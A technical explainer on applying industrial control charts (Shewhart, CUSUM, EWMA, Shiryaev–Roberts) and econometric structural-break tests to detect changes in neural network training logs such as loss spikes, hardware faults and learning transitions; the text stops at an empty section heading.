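# Change-point and regime-switching statistics for monitoring neural network training

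## What is being measured, and what counts as a change?

A change point is a time at which the process that generates a stream of data changes. Factory engineers developed the first detection methods to notice quickly when a production line had slipped out of adjustment. Econometricians and seismologists later developed their own for economic and earthquake data. A regime is the stretch of time between two consecutive change points, over which one statistical description of the data holds. In regime-switching models, the standard form of which is the hidden Markov model, an unobserved state determines the regime at each moment.

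Training a neural network also produces streams of data, often hundreds of thousands of values long. A change in one of these streams may mean that a chip has started to compute wrong answers, or that the model has just gained or lost an ability. The older methods could in principle identify when such events happened, but their inventors designed them for steadier processes than a network in training. How well they work here depends on which of their assumptions training breaks.

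### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and each step runs the same way. The program draws a batch, a sample of the training text. The model assigns probabilities to the tokens in the batch, and the program computes the loss, which is the average of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The program then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. Finally the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, moves them a little way against the gradient. For the plainest optimiser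 this is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t); B(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, B(t) for the batch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Large runs mostly use a more elaborate optimiser called AdamW, which scales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients. Engineers usually clip the gradient as well. If its overall length, the gradient norm, exceeds a limit (1.0 is common), they shrink it to the limit before the update.

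The learning rate follows a schedule. It rises from near zero to a peak during warmup, then either stays there or decays. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that step. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes the training of six open language models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Its main training took 450,000 steps on batches of 33.5 million tokens, and the learning rate stayed at its peak after warmup. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) document a far smaller run in unusual detail. That run took 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, a typical step took 28 seconds for most of the run, and they published a checkpoint every hundred steps.

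### What a run leaves behind

Each training step produces the loss and the gradient norm, so programs log them at every step. Any measurement that needs a separate test of the model takes extra computation, and programs record it much less often.

| Stream | How often | Values in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, gradient norm before clipping | Every step | 450,000 (largest model in *K2-Horizon*) |
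| Weight norms, the overall size of groups of weights | Every 100 steps | About 810 (Donaghy and colleagues) |
| Loss on held-out text | Every checkpoint, here every 100 steps | About 810 (Donaghy and colleagues) |
| Benchmark scores | Milestone checkpoints, usually every 5,000 steps | About 48 in 240,000 steps, at that spacing (*K2-Horizon*) |
| Statistics of the model's internal activity | Saved checkpoints only | As many as there are saved models |

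Training runs differ in what they measure and how often. The training log in *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, records training loss at every iteration and held-out loss at every thousandth. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes testing checkpoints at preset intervals on a separate cluster to avoid slowing the run. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, observe that a finished run often leaves only a loss curve and a few saved models, although a weight norm would add just one number per logged step.

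Sparse checkpoints limit how precisely a change can be dated afterwards. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied a change-point algorithm to an internal statistic computed at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a small public model. The algorithm placed a change at step 256, with the mean of the statistic rising from about 40 to 66. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 128 and 512, so the date is accurate to within about a factor of two. Twelve of the 19 checkpoints fall in the first 1,000 steps, and none fall between steps 64,000 and 143,000.

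Dense streams such as the training loss also have problems, because the loss depends on the text in each batch as well as on the model. In the run that Donaghy and colleagues document, the training loss, averaged over 2,000 steps, rose from 2.56 at 150 billion tokens to 2.66 at 250 billion, while the loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. They attribute the rise to the uneven mix of data in the batches. A detector monitoring only the training loss could have flagged a deterioration while the model was improving.

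The log of a large run can also split into branches, because when a run goes wrong, engineers resume it from an earlier checkpoint and abandon the steps after it. *K2-Horizon* counts 267 episodes of sudden high loss in the first phase of the largest run, 184 of them on branches that the team later discarded. Someone who studied only the history of the final model would see fewer than a third of these episodes.

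### Four kinds of change

A damaged chip can return wrong results without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during the training of its Gemini model. The paper simulated permanent chip defects in 7,664 training runs of small GPT-2 models and found four patterns. The loss spiked and recovered, spiked and kept getting worse, ended above its normal level with no obvious incident, or looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. No method that monitors only the loss could be expected to detect the last pattern. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of runs finished within 1% of the normal result.

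The visible size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to its harm. In *TrainSDC* (2026), errors injected into the attention mechanism's queries and keys, which control what tokens the model attends to, did more lasting damage, while errors injected elsewhere caused larger but shorter-lived changes in loss. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise.

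**Optimisation instability** occurs when the hardware works but the updates go wrong. The familiar sign is a loss spike, a sudden and usually brief jump in the training loss. In the largest run of *K2-Horizon*, one spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. Another raised it from about 0.9 to about 18. Half the episodes in the final history of that run's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. Most of the standard theory assumes that a change persists, which fits such short episodes poorly. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) treats a closer case, in which the mean shifts for a limited time and then returns.

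Instability can also develop slowly. In an early version of their run, Donaghy and colleagues saw the gradient norm rise gradually from roughly step 25,000, with no single step at which it jumped. They traced the rise to low-precision attention code that returned zero gradients for one set of weights, and it disappeared once they fixed the code.

**Learning transitions.** A learning transition is a short stretch of training in which an ability or an internal quantity changes much faster than before or after. Papers often call this a phase transition. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, where they trained a small network on half of all the possible equations for division modulo 97. Accuracy on those equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy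 on the unseen equations barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up, a rise that could not be predicted from the training accuracy.

Induction heads are the example from language models. An attention head is a component that lets the model use information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it, so after "A B … A" the model is more likely to predict "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form early in training, at the same point where models become sharply better at using long contexts and the training loss shows a bump. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of the bump also shifted when the heads formed and when the improvement occurred. They give strong evidence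 that induction heads cause most of the improvement in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models is correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the claim for small models by showing that a drop in loss follows the formation of the head in a network simple enough to describe with 19 numbers.

It is unclear how many such transitions a run contains. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of image classifiers by a tiny amount at different times. Before a certain point (about iteration 2,500 in one network), the change led training to an entirely different solution, and after it the change mattered far less. They conclude that training has two phases. In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) compared a language model's internal activity every 50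 steps and sorted the results into chaotic, transitional and stable regimes. A model with 124 million parameters was chaotic at 4% of checkpoints, and one with 1.5 billion at 64%. But these three regimes are little evidence of how many there really are, because McEntire defined them by setting two thresholds on a continuous measure, which would produce three regimes on any data.

**Shifts in behaviour** are changes in what the model does when someone tests or uses it. In *K2-Horizon*, the scores of a 3.7-billion-parameter model fell at one checkpoint partway through a later training stage, by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. One bad reading between two good ones could be a brief real change in the model or a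 fault in the test, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. In *Bielik 11B v3*, by contrast, a decline in benchmark scores usually indicated a problem in the data and seldom reversed. Slower declines can also be missed when other measures improve. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), the loss kept improving while the information that could be read out of the network declined.

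The four kinds overlap in the log. For example, a loss spike may come from a faulty chip or an unstable update, and the two can look alike. A change-point method estimates when the change happened, but someone still has to find the cause.

### Changes the operators make

Engineers deliberately cause some of the largest shifts in a training log. The biggest run in *K2-Horizon* had two phases. At the boundary, the team switched to a new mix of data, discarded the optimiser's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the old phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the new one. It fell to 0.98 by the end and never returned to 0.88. These losses were measured on different text, so the gap does not mean the model got worse. Almost any detector would correctly flag this boundary, but the team would learn nothing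 from the alert because it made the change itself.

Other operational changes are harder to spot. Donaghy and colleagues doubled the batch size for the last tenth of their run. A loss averaged over twice as many tokens should fluctuate less, so the engineers' decision changes the variance of the stream even if the mean stays the same. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two early loss spikes caused by abnormally repetitive text, such as one token filling the whole context. It also describes 16 small dips per phase, caused by duplicate documents at the same place in every data file. After the team moved to another cluster, a measure of how evenly the model spreads work among its parts also shifted because of the way the software added it up.

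Evaluators therefore need the run's change log as well as its loss curve, and should give a method no credit for detecting a scheduled change. Known changes are still useful for testing, because a method that misses a jump from 0.88 to 1.10 is unlikely to detect subtler events. Karlov and Kravatskiy test detection this way. They froze layers of an image classifier, pruned its weights or cut its learning rate at a known step, and compared the results with control runs without these changes.

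### The simplest change-point model

Suppose the observations x(1), x(2), … are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with fixed variance σ². Up to some unknown time the mean is μ₀, and afterwards it is μ₁:

x(t) ~ N(μ₀, σ²) for t < τ
x(t) ~ N(μ₁, σ²) for t ≥ τ

The change point is τ. Before τ, the process is "in control", a term from manufacturing, and any alarm is a false alarm.

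*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) contrasts two ways to look for τ, offline and online. Offline detection uses the complete record. For the model above, it can try every possible split and keep the one with the smallest total squared distance between the values and the average on their side of the split. To find several changes, this method needs a penalty for each extra break, because adding breaks never makes the fit worse. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses offline detection on grammar tests to find the checkpoint at which a model starts to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Online detection has to decide as each value arrives, without seeing later values. For example, the monitor in *K2-V2* (2025) checks the latest losses at every iteration.

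Let T be the time at which an online method raises its alarm, and τ the time of the change. The alarm is false if T comes before τ. Statisticians measure reliability by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change ever happens. They don't use the probability of a false alarm because, as *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) explains, it depends on how late the change comes and gets arbitrarily close to one for a late enough change. If the alarm comes after the change, the detection delay is T − τ. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) averages this delay only over cases with no earlier false alarm. A good method has a long average run length and a short detection delay, which *CHASM* (2026) labels ARL₀ and ARL₁.

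There is a trade-off between making false alarms rare and detecting changes quickly, as a crude rule shows. The rule raises an alarm whenever a single observation lies more than 3σ above μ₀. In control, this happens with probability 0.00135, so the average run length is about 740 observations. If the mean then rises by one σ, each new observation exceeds the threshold with probability 0.023, and the alarm takes about 44 observations on average. Raising the threshold to 4σ lengthens the average run length to about 31,600 observations but increases the average delay to about 740.

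Both quantities are measured in observations, so what they mean in training steps depends on how often the metric is recorded. On a loss logged at each of 450,000 steps, the 3σ rule would produce around 600 false alarms, and a delay of 44 steps would be trivial. On benchmark scores taken every 5,000 steps, false alarms would be rare, but a delay of 44 observations would last 220,000 steps, about half the run.

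### Three assumptions

Besides the shape of the noise, most change-point and regime-switching methods rely on some combination of three assumptions.

- The number of regimes is known. Training puts this in doubt because researchers have no agreed count, and McEntire finds three regimes where Zhou and colleagues describe two.
- Transitions are separable, so that each one is short and ends before the next begins. The training loss is an average over every token in a batch, so abilities that the model acquires at different times and speeds can merge into one smooth curve.
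- Each regime is stationary, meaning that the mean, variance and correlations of the stream do not depend on time. A network in training is supposed to keep improving, and in the run of Donaghy and colleagues the held-out loss falls roughly as 3.44 × T^(−0.050), with T here the number of training tokens in billions, so the mean never settles.

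## How do industrial control charts raise an alarm?

A control chart plots measurements from a process as they arrive, with limits that mark when an operator should look for a cause. Each chart below summarizes the data in one or two numbers, updates them with every new measurement, and raises an alarm when one of them crosses a threshold. The charts differ mainly in how much these numbers depend on earlier measurements.

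### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart at AT&T in 1924, as Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) recount in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*. He wanted to separate the variation that any stable process produces from variation with a specific cause that engineers can remove. *Quality Control* (1927), a Bell Labs paper, defines a controlled product as one whose deviations from the average are no larger than chance would explain.

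The chart expresses each observation as a distance from the in-control mean μ₀, in standard deviations, and raises an alarm when that distance is too large:

z(n) = (x(n) − μ₀) / σ
alarm if |z(n)| > 3

The crude 3σ rule in the previous section uses only the upper limit of this chart. Adding the lower limit doubles the chance of a false alarm and halves the average run length, to about 370 observations.

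A Shewhart chart judges the process by the latest observation alone, so it is weak against small and moderate shifts, as Parakulum and Li (2025) point out in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*. Factories have long added rules to compensate, such as raising an alarm after eight points in a row on the same side of the mean. These rules catch small shifts sooner but shorten the in-control run length considerably.

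### CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive observations, in a method now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive it from the log-likelihood ratio. Let f₀ be the probability density of an observation before the change and f₁ the density after it. Each observation then contributes

ℓ(n) = log [ f₁(x(n)) / f₀(x(n)) ]

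which is positive when the observation is more probable under f₁. The average of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it, so a running sum of ℓ drifts downwards and then turns up.

If an engineer knew that any change must have happened at step j, the natural test would be to sum ℓ from j onwards and compare the total with a threshold. The change time is unknown, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest total:

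W(n) = max over j of [ ℓ(j) + … + ℓ(n) ]

Computing this does not require storing the past. Once the total from some starting point falls below zero, starting afresh at the next observation always does better, so the old starting point can be dropped for good. That leaves a one-line update:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n)), with W(0) = 0
alarm if W(n) ≥ b

For normal data whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, ℓ(n) works out as δ(z(n) − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the version that engineers use, with a second sum for downward shifts:

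C⁺(n) = max(0, C⁺(n−1) + z(n) − k)
C⁻(n) = max(0, C⁻(n−1) − z(n) − k)
alarm if either exceeds h

In the derivation, the constant k, called the slack, equals δ/2, half the shift the chart is meant to detect. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control (2026)* give 0.5 as the common default, which targets a shift of one standard deviation. With that slack, the upper sum falls by an average of half a standard deviation per observation while the process is in control, until it reaches zero, and rises by an average of half a standard deviation per observation after the targeted shift.

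*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with seven simulated observations with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, followed by eight with a mean of about 56.5. The Shewhart limits are 35 and 65, and no observation reaches them. The largest value, 60.7, comes before the change. The upper CUSUM is 0.14 just before the change, then rises with each observation and crosses the threshold of 5 at the fifth, when it reaches 5.91.

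The same sum gives a rough estimate of when the change began, because it was last at zero just before the evidence started to build. Here the estimate is poor because a few high values lifted the sum slightly above zero from the second observation, six observations before the true change.

### EWMA

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts proposed in 1959, keeps a smoothed version of the data:

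E(n) = λ z(n) + (1 − λ) E(n−1), with E(0) = 0
alarm if |E(n)| > L √(λ / (2 − λ))

The smoothing constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and L sets the width of the limits. The exact limits are narrower for the first few observations. At λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart. At λ = 0.2 the weight on an observation halves about every three steps, so old data fade gradually from the average. CUSUM gives equal weight to every observation since it last reached zero.

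In the textbook example, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 raises its alarm two observations before the CUSUM. This lead is due to chance, since the two charts are almost equally fast on average when they have the same in-control run length. The table gives the chapter's average run lengths for two-sided charts, with the shift present from the start.

| Shift in mean (σ) | Shewhart, limits ±3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
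|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so many factories run both.

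### Page–Hinkley and Shiryaev–Roberts

The Page–Hinkley test is CUSUM with different bookkeeping. It lets the sum run freely and compares it with its lowest value so far. In the version common in software for data streams, the average of all the data so far, x̄(n), replaces the known mean:

m(n) = m(n−1) + x(n) − x̄(n) − ν
alarm if m(n) − min(m(1), …, m(n)) > H

Here ν is a tolerance that serves as the slack, and H is the threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that a sum minus its running minimum equals the CUSUM statistic, so with a known mean the two methods would raise the same alarms. Using the running average removes the need to know μ₀, but after a change the average starts to include data from after the change.

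The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works with the likelihood ratio itself, Λ(n) = f₁(x(n)) / f₀(x(n)):

R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) Λ(n), with R(0) = 0
alarm if R(n) ≥ A

R(n) is the sum, over every possible starting point, of the likelihood ratio from that point to the present, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest term. This sum comes from a Bayesian treatment with a random change time, in the limit as a change at any given step becomes very improbable. In control, Λ averages exactly one, so R grows by one per observation on average, and the average run length must be at least the threshold A.

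*Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) compares the detection delays of the two methods when both are set to an average run length of 10,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, the worst-case delay was 14.8 observations for CUSUM and 15.7 for Shiryaev–Roberts. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it was 605 for CUSUM and 684 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The ranking reversed when the change came long after monitoring began and followed many false alarms, with delays of 531 for CUSUM and 516 for Shiryaev–Roberts. A long training run is closer to this second setting, but a 3% difference is unlikely to determine which method to use.

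### What the optimality results say

Page designed CUSUM as a practical tool and did not prove that it was the best one. Lorden (1971) gave the first proof of that kind in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) set out the argument in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden considered only methods whose average run length is at least some number γ. He scored each by its worst case, which is the expected delay maximised over every possible change time and every possible history of data before the change. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this score as the longest average delay, guaranteed however the earlier data behaved. CUSUM's worst case occurs when the statistic is at zero as the change arrives, because any positive value is already closer to the alarm threshold.

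The proof treats CUSUM as a stream of separate tests, one starting at each observation. A single test adds up ℓ from its own starting point and stops if the total reaches b. In control, the probability that it ever stops is at most e^(−b). Lorden showed that if a new test begins at every step and the first to stop raises the alarm, the average run length is at least e^b. A threshold of b = log γ therefore guarantees a run length of γ or more. The worst-case delay is then approximately

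log γ / I

where I is the average of ℓ after the change, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. He also proved that no method can beat this rate as γ grows. In 1986 Moustakides went further and proved that CUSUM, with its threshold tuned to give a run length of exactly γ, has the smallest possible worst-case delay for every γ.

For a mean shift of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds about 4.6 observations to the delay when δ is 1, and four times as many when δ is 0.5. The formula describes how the delay grows but can be a poor guide to its size. At a run length of 10,000 and a δ of 0.1, it gives 1,842 observations, about three times the 605 that Moustakides and colleagues computed.

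These results require independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is abrupt and permanent. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite later work by Lai that extends the approximate result to dependent data, but CUSUM then needs a correct model of the dependence. Lorden handled a shift of unknown size by maximising over the size as well as the starting point, which keeps the same rate of growth but takes much more computation.

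A fixed slack takes less work and is often good enough, but it makes the chart insensitive to small shifts. If the true shift is smaller than the slack, the sum still drifts downwards after the change, and only a run of chance high values can carry it over the threshold. In training, nobody knows in advance what most changes will look like in the data, so we usually can't specify the post-change distribution f₁. CUSUM's optimality theorems assume that f₁ is known, so they don't show that CUSUM is optimal for a loss curve.

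### False alarms over 1.1 million steps

The textbook settings were made for processes where an operator can investigate an alarm every few hundred measurements. Suppose a training run lasts 1.1 million steps, a little over twice as many as in the largest run in *K2-Horizon*, and a chart monitors one value per step. If the values were independent and normal, and the chart restarted after each alarm, the Shewhart chart would raise about 1,100,000 / 370 ≈ 2,970 false alarms and the CUSUM about 1,100,000 / 465 ≈ 2,360, more than anyone would investigate.

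Allowing one false alarm per run requires an average run length of 1.1 million. For the Shewhart chart, the probability that a point falls outside the limits must then be one in 1.1 million, which for normal data puts the limits 4.91 standard deviations from the mean.

For CUSUM with a slack of 0.5, the run length is nearly proportional to e^h when the threshold h is large. In the figures from Moustakides and colleagues, a one-sided chart with e^h = 1,574 has a run length of 10,000, or about 6.4 e^h. A two-sided chart raises false alarms on both sides, so each side needs a run length of 2.2 million. Solving 6.4 e^h = 2,200,000 gives a threshold of about 12.75. After a one-sigma shift, the sum gains half a unit per step, so each extra unit of threshold adds two steps of delay.

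| Chart | Threshold (σ) | False alarms in 1.1 million steps | Average delay after a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 3 | 2,970 | 44 steps |
| Shewhart | 4.91 | 1 | 21,700 steps |
| CUSUM | 5 | 2,360 | 10 steps |
| CUSUM | 12.75 | 1 | 26 steps |

The run that Donaghy and colleagues documented took 28 seconds a step. At that pace, 26 steps take 12 minutes and 21,700 take a week, so accumulation is far more valuable in long runs than it was in the factory. Accumulation also makes it possible to monitor many streams with little added delay. Monitoring 100 streams, with still only one false alarm per run among them, would raise the CUSUM threshold to about 17.4 and the delay to about 35 steps.

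A Shewhart chart can catch brief events that a CUSUM misses. A single step six standard deviations above the mean exceeds the raised Shewhart limit, but adds only 5.5 to a CUSUM, which raises an alarm at 12.75. Many of the loss episodes in *K2-Horizon* were nearly as short. A four-step episode would have to average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean to trigger a CUSUM starting from zero.

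These figures assume that losses follow a normal distribution even in the far tail and are independent between steps. Real losses satisfy neither assumption exactly, so the figures are a best case.

### Learning what normal looks like

Every formula so far uses μ₀ and σ. In a factory, engineers estimate them in a stage called Phase I. They collect and plot data, remove any abnormal stretches with an identifiable cause, and calculate the mean and standard deviation from the rest. In Phase II, they hold those estimates fixed and monitor the process. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for Phase I.

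One hundred observations are far too few to estimate the mean and σ for a run of 1.1 million steps. The average of 100 independent observations typically misses the true mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. Siegmund's standard approximation for CUSUM run lengths shows that, at a threshold of 12.75, an error of that size would raise the number of false alarms from one to about five, and an estimate of σ that is 10% too low would raise it to about ten. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* includes a simulated Phase I of 100 observations that puts σ at 4.5 when the true value is 5. To compensate for such errors, the chapter widens the limits until the run length meets its target with 90% probability, which raises L from 2.938 to 3.384 for the EWMA with λ = 0.2.

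A training run can supply thousands of observations, which shrinks the estimation error, but the estimate also has to stay accurate after Phase I. If the loss later falls by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chart raises as many extra alarms as it would if the estimate had been off by that amount from the start.

The spread of the data can change as well as the mean. When Donaghy and colleagues doubled their batch size, the step-to-step noise in the loss should have fallen by up to 30%, which makes a chart of the mean fluctuate less and respond more slowly without raising an alarm. D. M. Hawkins recommended a companion CUSUM for the spread, applied to (√|z(n)| − 0.822) / 0.349, which is close to standard normal in control and rises or falls with σ. With an in-control run length of about 250, this chart takes 34 observations on average to detect a 32% increase in the standard deviation,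 compared with 158 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity.

In Phase II monitoring, engineers often restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero after a repair, in case the repair has failed. At the textbook settings, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while shortening the average in-control run length only from 465 to 430. The same practice suits a training run that has just been rewound to an earlier checkpoint, since the rewind may not have fixed the problem.

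### Phase I for a run that happens once

A factory makes the same part for months, so its Phase I data come from the process it will monitor. A large training run usually lacks comparable data because it happens only once and each stage differs from the one before. Manufacturers have faced milder versions of this problem and have several ways to handle it.

Hawkins published a self-starting CUSUM in 1987 for processes with no history. It has no separate Phase I. Each new observation is compared with the mean x̄(n−1) and standard deviation s(n−1) of all the earlier ones:

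T(n) = √((n−1)/n) · (x(n) − x̄(n−1)) / s(n−1)

When the process is in control and the data are independent and normal, T(n) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Converting T(n) to the equivalent standard normal value lets an ordinary CUSUM use it from the third observation onwards. Hawkins paired a chart for the mean with one for the spread.

When the baseline is the average of all observations so far, a change soon contaminates it. If the mean shifts by δ after m observations, then j observations later the apparent shift has shrunk to δ·m/(m + j). With m = 20 and a one-sigma shift, the apparent shift halves after 20 more observations, and a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 stops rising. With 10,000 steps of history, a delay of 26 steps would make almost no difference. The more serious difficulty in training is that the chart measures departures from the conditions at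 the start of the process. Training is meant to move the network away from its initial state, so the chart would eventually raise an alarm because the model was learning.

Factories that make small batches of many products pool their measurements on one chart. They plot the difference between each measurement and its product's target value, assuming that every product varies by the same amount. A training monitor could similarly subtract the loss expected at each step, predicted from smaller runs or earlier runs of the same design, and chart the difference. Karlov and Kravatskiy could use full control runs because their image classifiers were small. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, one control run would double the cost of training and provide only one example of a normal run.

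Limits can also come from requirements. In the textbook chapter's example, the limits for the diameter of holes in surgical tables are set without any Phase I, from the specification of 0.25 ± 0.01 and an assumed standard deviation of a quarter of the tolerance. A training team could set a tolerance for the gradient norm in the same way. An alarm would then mean that the value had become unacceptable, not necessarily that the process had changed, and the run-length tables would apply only if the assumed standard deviation happened to be right.

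*Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the acceptable detection delay for a given post-change distribution and minimising the frequency of false alarms. This suits training in that a team often knows how quickly it must react. If the team saves a checkpoint every hundred steps, it loses little work when an alarm comes a few dozen steps late. But the method needs a description of the change in advance, which a team is more likely to have for a known hardware fault than for an unfamiliar shift in behaviour.

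Phase I supplies a mean and a spread, and the spread is easier to estimate from a single run. Small-batch factories estimate it from the differences between successive observations. For independent normal data, the average absolute difference divided by 1.128 gives an estimate of σ. A slow decline in the training loss barely affects these differences. The mean is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast of what the loss would be at the next step if nothing went wrong.

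## How do econometricians date breaks and infer hidden regimes?

Economists have a similar problem to the engineers of a large training run. A national economy has only one history, and there is no control run to compare it with. Their usual starting point is a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others:

y(t) = β′x(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) might be economic growth in quarter t, x(t) a list of predictors such as growth in earlier quarters, β their coefficients, and e(t) the error. A structural break is a lasting change in β or in the variance of the errors. If the only predictor is a constant, β is the mean of the series, and a break in β is the same mean shift that control charts are used to detect.

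Econometricians have two main ways to model change. Structural-break methods estimate when a model's coefficients changed, and regime-switching models estimate which hidden state the economy was in at each date.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, applies when the analyst already has a date in mind. The analyst fits the regression to the whole sample, then separately to the data before and after the date T₁, and compares the sums of squared errors, SSE and SSE(T₁):

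F(T₁) = [(SSE − SSE(T₁)) / k] / [SSE(T₁) / (n − m)]

There are n observations, k coefficients that may change, and m coefficients in total in the split regression. Splitting the sample can never make the fit worse, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If there was no break and both sides have many observations, k × F approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. When only one coefficient may change, the threshold for declaring a break at a 1% false-positive rate is 6.63. This version assumes equal error variance on both sides, so Hansen (2012), in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, recommends the Wald test, which drops that assumption.

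A Chow test needs a break date chosen independently of the data being tested. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists associate that year with a slowdown because output slowed afterwards, so a Chow test at 1974 uses a date that was picked after looking at the data. In the training run of Donaghy and colleagues, the step at which the batch size doubled is a legitimate date for a Chow test because the engineers set it, whereas a step that a researcher picks because the loss curve bends there is not.

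### Searching for the date

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 computing the statistic at every possible date and keeping the largest value. Few people used his test because nobody knew how large that maximum would be by chance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the maximum's distribution for a wide class of models.

The usual theory fails here because, if no break occurred, the break date has no true value to estimate. The analyst computes a test statistic for each candidate date and takes the largest. Neighbouring dates split the data almost identically, so their statistics are close together. Searching a thousand dates therefore produces a false positive far less often than a thousand independent tests would, but much more often than a single test. With one coefficient, Hansen gives a 1% critical value of 12.16,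 compared with 6.63 for a date fixed in advance. With seven coefficients, the values are 26.72 and 18.48. If no break occurred, an analyst who searched over dates but still used 6.63 would find one about 12% of the time.

Published critical values can be wrong. In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) reported that his critical values for eight coefficients were too small, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% actually had a rate of 8.4%.

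The search must also avoid the ends of the sample, where one side has too few observations for a reliable fit. Hansen recommends trimming the first and last 15%, which suits economic data better than training data. In Pythia-410M, a 15% trim removes the first 21,450 steps, including step 256, where *The Ignition Index* found a change. A much narrower trim is reasonable when observations are dense. Trimming 0.1% from each end of a 450,000-step loss log leaves at least 450 observations on each side of a candidate break. It raises the 1% critical value for one coefficient only to about 15, so a shift has to be about 12% larger to cross it than with a 15% trim.

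O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the predictors are highly persistent or the error variance changes. A regression that predicts the training loss from its own recent values could have both problems. To address them, O'Reilly and Whelan replace the published critical values with ones simulated by a wild bootstrap.

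Hansen's analysis of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 uses a related method and shows how much the choice of method can matter. The largest statistic for a break in the seven coefficients was 27, which is significant at the 1% level by Andrews's theory (p = 0.008). Hansen then kept the predictors fixed, generated artificial growth figures with no break and with errors as variable as the real ones, and recomputed the largest statistic many times. About 11% of the simulated values were at least 27, which left little evidence for a break in the coefficients. The evidence for a break in the variance of growth held up under the same check. Such a simulation would be a sensible minimum for a training log, but Hansen's version requires errors that are uncorrelated over time.

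### How precisely can a break be dated?

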